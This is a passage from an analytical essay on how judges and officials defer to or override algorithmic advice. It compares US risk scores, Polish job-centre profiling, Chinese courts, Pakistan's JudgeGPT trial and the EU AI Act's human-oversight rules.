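The best evidence on how judges respond to advice comes from American risk scores, which estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime or miss a court date. The first randomised field trial of such advice covered 1,891 cases and tested the Public Safety Assessment, a score that combines nine factors. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges who saw the recommendation followed it 70% of the time but made about as many mistakes as judges who didn't see it.

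Like any count of overrides, the 70% doesn't show how many decisions the advice changed. The comparison of mistakes is more useful, though the trial could have missed a small effect. Suppose the cases split evenly between the two groups, about 945 in each, and 30% of defendants in each had the bad outcome. The margin of error for the difference is then:

1.96 × √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 945) ≈ 0.04

A true fall from 30% to 27% could easily have gone unnoticed, but a fall from 30% to 20% would almost certainly have shown up.

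Other American studies also found frequent overrides. The score that Virginia judges use in sentencing lost influence over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence so far does not suggest that judges rely too much on these tools.

Frequent overrides aren't necessarily good or bad. Virginia's judges departed from the advice in favour of defendants of certain ages or with certain family or job circumstances, but they also gave Black defendants longer sentences than the advice suggested. In a study of 62 judges setting bail, some did better than the algorithm, apparently because they made good use of details it lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. Judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, which does little to predict whether they will misbehave. Researchers who compared the Public Safety Assessment with judges working alone found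 the assessment harsher and more often wrong. Pressing those judges to follow it would have made their decisions worse.

### Clerks who almost never override

Officials outside the courts can behave differently. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Clerks interviewed applicants and could change the profile the software assigned. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that clerks changed the profile in fewer than one in 100 cases. They had little time, some feared trouble with their superiors, and many thought the computer was objective. Poland abolished the profiling in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal objected that a ministerial regulation, rather than a statute, set out which data it used.

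The low rate may partly mean that clerks agreed with the software, since the profiles were broad and both clerk and program relied on the same answers. But the reasons clerks gave closely resemble the pressures on Chinese judges, even though the clerks work in a country with competitive elections and no ruling party over its job centres. Officials evidently can defer to software without Chinese institutions, and a heavy caseload and worry about a superior may be enough to make them do so.

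An American judge who rejects a risk score has little to fear from a manager, while a Chinese judge is in a position more like the Polish clerk's. This contrast fits the earlier calculation, in which the more an official stands to lose by rejecting advice, the surer they must be before doing so. But it can't prove that hierarchy explains the gap between 30% and less than 1%, because the three groups do different work with different tools.

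### What an explanation costs

Some democracies also make judges explain unusual sentences. According to Cai, Dutch judges must give specific reasons when they punish someone more severely than the prosecutor recommended. German judges explain even minor sentences orally, and in more serious cases they also give written reasons, which a higher court can review on appeal.

Under Chinese sentencing guidelines, judges may adjust the calculated sentence by up to 20%. If the result still doesn't fit the crime, they must refer the case to the adjudication committee.

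Who reads a judge's explanation matters at least as much as whether the judge has to write one. Dutch and German judges explain their decisions to the defendant and the appeal court, while a Chinese judge who answers a deviation warning may have to persuade a superior instead.

The Dutch rule also covers only harsher sentences, and other courts could apply the same idea to software. In the burglary example, the program did not account for the defendant being only the driver and suggested 39.6 months instead of 27.7. A judge who had to explain only sentences above the suggestion could correct this mistake without giving an explanation. The rule would also make unjustified leniency easier, so a court worried about bribery might want another check, such as Wu's comparison of a judge's sentences over many cases.

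### Who sees the alerts and the records

No study from another country seems to compare sending alerts to an official with sending them to the official's superior. The Polish clerks' fear of their superiors suggests that it matters who receives the alert, but an agency could test this directly by sending alerts to superiors in half its offices and to the officials themselves in the rest.

Brazil's Supreme Court has used a different arrangement, described in *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025). A program called VICTOR checks whether an appeal raises one of 28 recognised constitutional issues. A civil servant makes the final decision in every case, and VICTOR can return "inconclusive". Software with that option should raise fewer false alarms, but it leaves more cases for people to sort.

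Courts and agencies can record what officials do without giving the records to the officials' managers. In Pakistan, researchers used the logs of an AI assistant to study what judges asked it. Chinese courts could study over-reliance on AI the same way, if judges trusted that the logs would not be used to evaluate them. Yibin's practice of recording supervisors as well as judges would also suit agencies elsewhere.

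### Where the norm comes from

Researchers can check a risk score against what happened later. If it gives each of 100 released defendants a 20% chance of missing their court date, about 20 should miss it. This check is imperfect because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released, and because arrest records also depend on how heavily the police patrol a neighbourhood. Still, events outside the courtroom can show that the score or the judge was wrong.

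A sentencing norm has no such outside check, which is why it misses mistakes that all judges make.

One American study shows that learning from past decisions can be both useful and dangerous. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that a model trained to predict bail judges' decisions, without information about later crimes, made better release decisions than the judges did. Presumably it reproduced the sensible patterns in their decisions and left out some of the erratic ones. This supports Bai's and Wu's view that a collective norm can produce better decisions than individual judges.

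But the same judges shared a habit of giving too much weight to the current charge. They released risky defendants accused of something minor and treated safer defendants as dangerous if the charge was serious. Researchers could detect this only by looking at what released defendants went on to do. Under a norm based on the judges' decisions, the habit would have counted as correct.

This finding applies to any agency that trains software on its own past decisions. Suppose a benefits office wrongly refuses most applicants with no fixed address. A program trained on those refusals will recommend more of them, and a caseworker who grants the benefit will appear to be departing from normal practice. The office could check the program against refusals overturned on appeal, but that record would leave out people who never appealed.

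### Training changes what judges ask for

The Pakistani trial separates the effect of having an AI tool from the effect of knowing how to use it. Mehmood and colleagues randomly divided trial judges into three groups:

- One group got JudgeGPT, an assistant that draws on Pakistani statutes and rulings, and training in how to use it.
- Another got JudgeGPT with a general course on technology and law.
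- The control group got only the general course.

Judges with the specific training used the assistant four times as much as those who took the general course. Courts with more of these trained judges also resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, the gain was 1,848 cases a year per district, or 6.3%.

This figure is an average for whole districts in which only some judges had the assistant and the training, so it is not directly comparable with Shenzhen's 50%. If those judges made up a quarter of a district's judges and produced the whole gain, each would have resolved about 25% more cases. The design is still much stronger than Shenzhen's comparison of two years, because judges were chosen at random to get the assistant.

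The rate of appeals fell slightly, and the writing in the judgments did not get worse. As in Shenzhen, neither result shows that judges caught the tool's mistakes.

Training's effect on what judges asked JudgeGPT to do may matter more for oversight. Trained judges used it more to improve or summarise text and asked it fewer open-ended legal questions. Judges can check an edit of their own paragraph relatively easily, whereas verifying an answer to "What is the law on this?" takes research. Summaries still carry the risk described earlier.

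China's mostly optional training therefore looks like a weakness that courts could fix without changing any institution. But the fourfold difference may be smaller where judges already know the technology, since only about a quarter of the Pakistani judges were familiar with language models before the trial.

### The same words in different courts

Many countries promise transparency, fairness and freedom from bias in their rules on judicial AI. Lim and Akdemir compared what these words mean in China and in common-law courts, mainly those of the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia.

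| Word | Common-law courts | Chinese courts |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The output is accurate in this case, and the other side can test it | The system as a whole gives consistent, officially approved results |
| Bias | A threat to a person's right to equal treatment | A threat to social stability, or a technical fault |
| Transparency | The parties can see the reasons and challenge them | Supervisors can see what judges are doing |
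| Fairness | The parties have a real chance to influence the decision | Courts follow uniform procedures that serve the state's aims |

A Chinese court could call a system transparent because it logs every step a judge takes, even if the court tells the defendant nothing. A foreign buyer who saw only the word "transparent" in a contract might expect the system to give defendants information.

Lim and Akdemir's account of China is neater than their evidence supports. They write that Faxin 2.0 sends deviation warnings to superiors, but they date the system to 2020 and cite an official white paper from 2019 for the claim. Their summary of the SPC's aims is more convincing than their description of what each system does.

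Common-law courts also fall short of their own definition. In 2013 a Wisconsin court sentenced Eric Loomis after considering his score from COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending. Loomis knew about the score, but the company kept the program's weights secret, so he couldn't work out why he had received it. The state's Supreme Court still upheld the sentence.

*How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains that outside experts for the defence may be able to examine a secret program, but only if a judge orders it. They then have to work within the trial's timetable and under strict confidentiality. Unlike a Chinese defendant, an American one knows that the score exists and can invoke constitutional rights to due process and equal protection. But trade secrets obstruct the defence in both countries, so that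 problem doesn't depend on Chinese politics.

Appeals and published decisions can bring errors to light. Lim and Akdemir mention an American divorce case in which an appeal court reversed a trial judge's ruling that relied on nonexistent court decisions. Outsiders could learn about this error, but one case can't show how many others go unnoticed.

Brazil is a useful third comparison because, like China, it has an enormous caseload, digital records and a central body that sets policy for the courts. Yet its 2025 rules ban some uses of AI, such as predicting reoffending from personality traits, and classify others as high-risk. Courts must enter every AI tool in a national register and train their staff. American courts have been more cautious and decentralised, with many local experiments. Ferrari and colleagues attribute China's rapid adoption partly to its ambitions in AI and its wish to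 raise the standing of the courts.

Central control and crowded courts evidently don't have to lead to a system built around supervising judges. But *JudgeGPT* is better evidence of what Brazil's rules require than of whether courts follow them, and Ferrari, a federal judge, helped draft those rules. Some Brazilian results, like the Chinese ones, also lack a comparison group. After Brazil's Superior Court of Justice introduced a program that groups similar appeals, the federal government filed 11.2% fewer appeals of one kind than a year earlier, but the program may not have been the cause.

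### What the EU's oversight duties would catch

The European Union's AI Act puts human oversight into law. It classifies AI that helps courts interpret facts and law as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, companies must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. In the wording reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, the people in charge must be able to:

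- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine too readily;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it.

Another article of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use these systems to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, according to the compliance guide *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*. In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems* criticises the Act for being much less clear about what users must do than about its general aims.

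These duties don't yet apply to courts. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those in courts, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

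Older systems may have more time to comply. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the new regulation clarifies their grace period. The original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring such systems into compliance.

The table compares the duties with failures and weaknesses found in China.

| Failure in China | Closest duty in the Act | Would it catch the failure? |
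|---|---|---|
| A ranking puts the wrong case first and gives no reasons | Overseers can interpret the output | Probably, if the judge can see what the ranking gave weight to |
| A summary leaves out the deciding fact | Overseers remain aware of automation bias | Only if the judge still reads the file |
| Most alerts are wrong | Overseers understand the system's limits | Only if they learn what share of alerts are right |
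| A judge is afraid to override the advice | Overseers can override and have authority | On paper, but a superior can still hold it against the judge |
| All judges make the same mistake, and the norm copies it | None of the oversight duties | No, because no alert appears |
| The prosecutor passes on the software's advice | The prosecutor's office oversees its own system, if the Act covers it | Doubtful, since the judge may not know about it |
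| Judges get no training in checking AI | Overseers have training | Yes |
| A defendant doesn't know the court used AI | A separate duty to inform people | Yes, if the system counts as high-risk |
| A leader pressures a judge in private | None | No |

The third row shows why an accuracy figure is not enough. In the earlier example, a system with 40 correct alerts and 95 false ones assessed 895 of 1,000 judgments correctly. A supplier could truthfully advertise it as 90% accurate, even though 70% of its alerts were wrong.

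The Act's greatest weakness here is its treatment of overrides. It requires that an official be able to reject the advice, which Polish clerks could do but almost never did. A court could comply by adding an override button, even if the division head received a list of everyone who pressed it. The requirement that overseers have "authority" might rule this out, but only if regulators interpret it to mean freedom from reprisals. A better test would be to publish how often officials override the advice and what happens to those who do.

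Some systems may also be exempt from these duties. As adopted in 2024, the Act exempts certain software that does preparatory work, improves something a person has already finished, or detects departures from earlier decision patterns without influencing the finished decision. A supplier might claim these exemptions for file summaries, language editing and deviation warnings. The claim is weak for a warning about a draft, since the judge hasn't finished, and for a summary that affects the outcome. The exemptions also don't cover software that profiles people, so the duties should apply to most sentencing aids and perhaps to programs that rate individual judges.

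Technical standards could settle some of these questions, but by October 2026 only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covered quality management. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the Omnibus largely cosmetic and says it mainly gave Brussels more time. She argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. The table suggests another problem, that companies could meet the oversight duties without preventing the failures that matter most.

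### Is China too different to learn from?

Findings about Chinese courts, even if they are accurate, may not apply to democracies. Chinese judges answer to Party members, face liability for life and work from politically filtered records, so they may respond to software in ways that independent judges would not.

Lim and Akdemir answer a version of this objection. They chose China because the two systems rest on such different premises, which makes it easier to see that a shared vocabulary hides disagreement. They also argue that international rules will have to cover both kinds of court, and that anyone who refuses to study one kind can't anticipate how the rules will fail there.

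This justifies comparing what the courts mean by "fairness", but it doesn't show that Chinese judges' behaviour will recur elsewhere. Lim and Akdemir argue that legal procedure can't be separated from politics, which makes recurrence harder to argue for. If they are right, a deviation warning is partly a political institution, and a country that copies the software without the hierarchy has built a different institution.

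Some findings apply under any government because they follow from arithmetic. When errors are rare, a system that flags them will raise mostly false alarms, and an average of past decisions includes any mistake the decision-makers share. Findings about deference depend on the official's position, so they apply best to agencies where staff have heavy caseloads and managers track how often they override the system. The Polish evidence supports this, but it comes from one programme.

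Other findings are harder to apply outside China. The rules on politically sensitive cases have no counterpart in a court whose leaders cannot intervene in a colleague's case. Lifelong liability may also give Chinese judges a reason to follow a machine, and judges elsewhere don't have that reason.

American judges' readiness to reject risk scores is encouraging, but it is a poor guide to whether a junior immigration officer will reject a recommendation when a supervisor can see every rejection.
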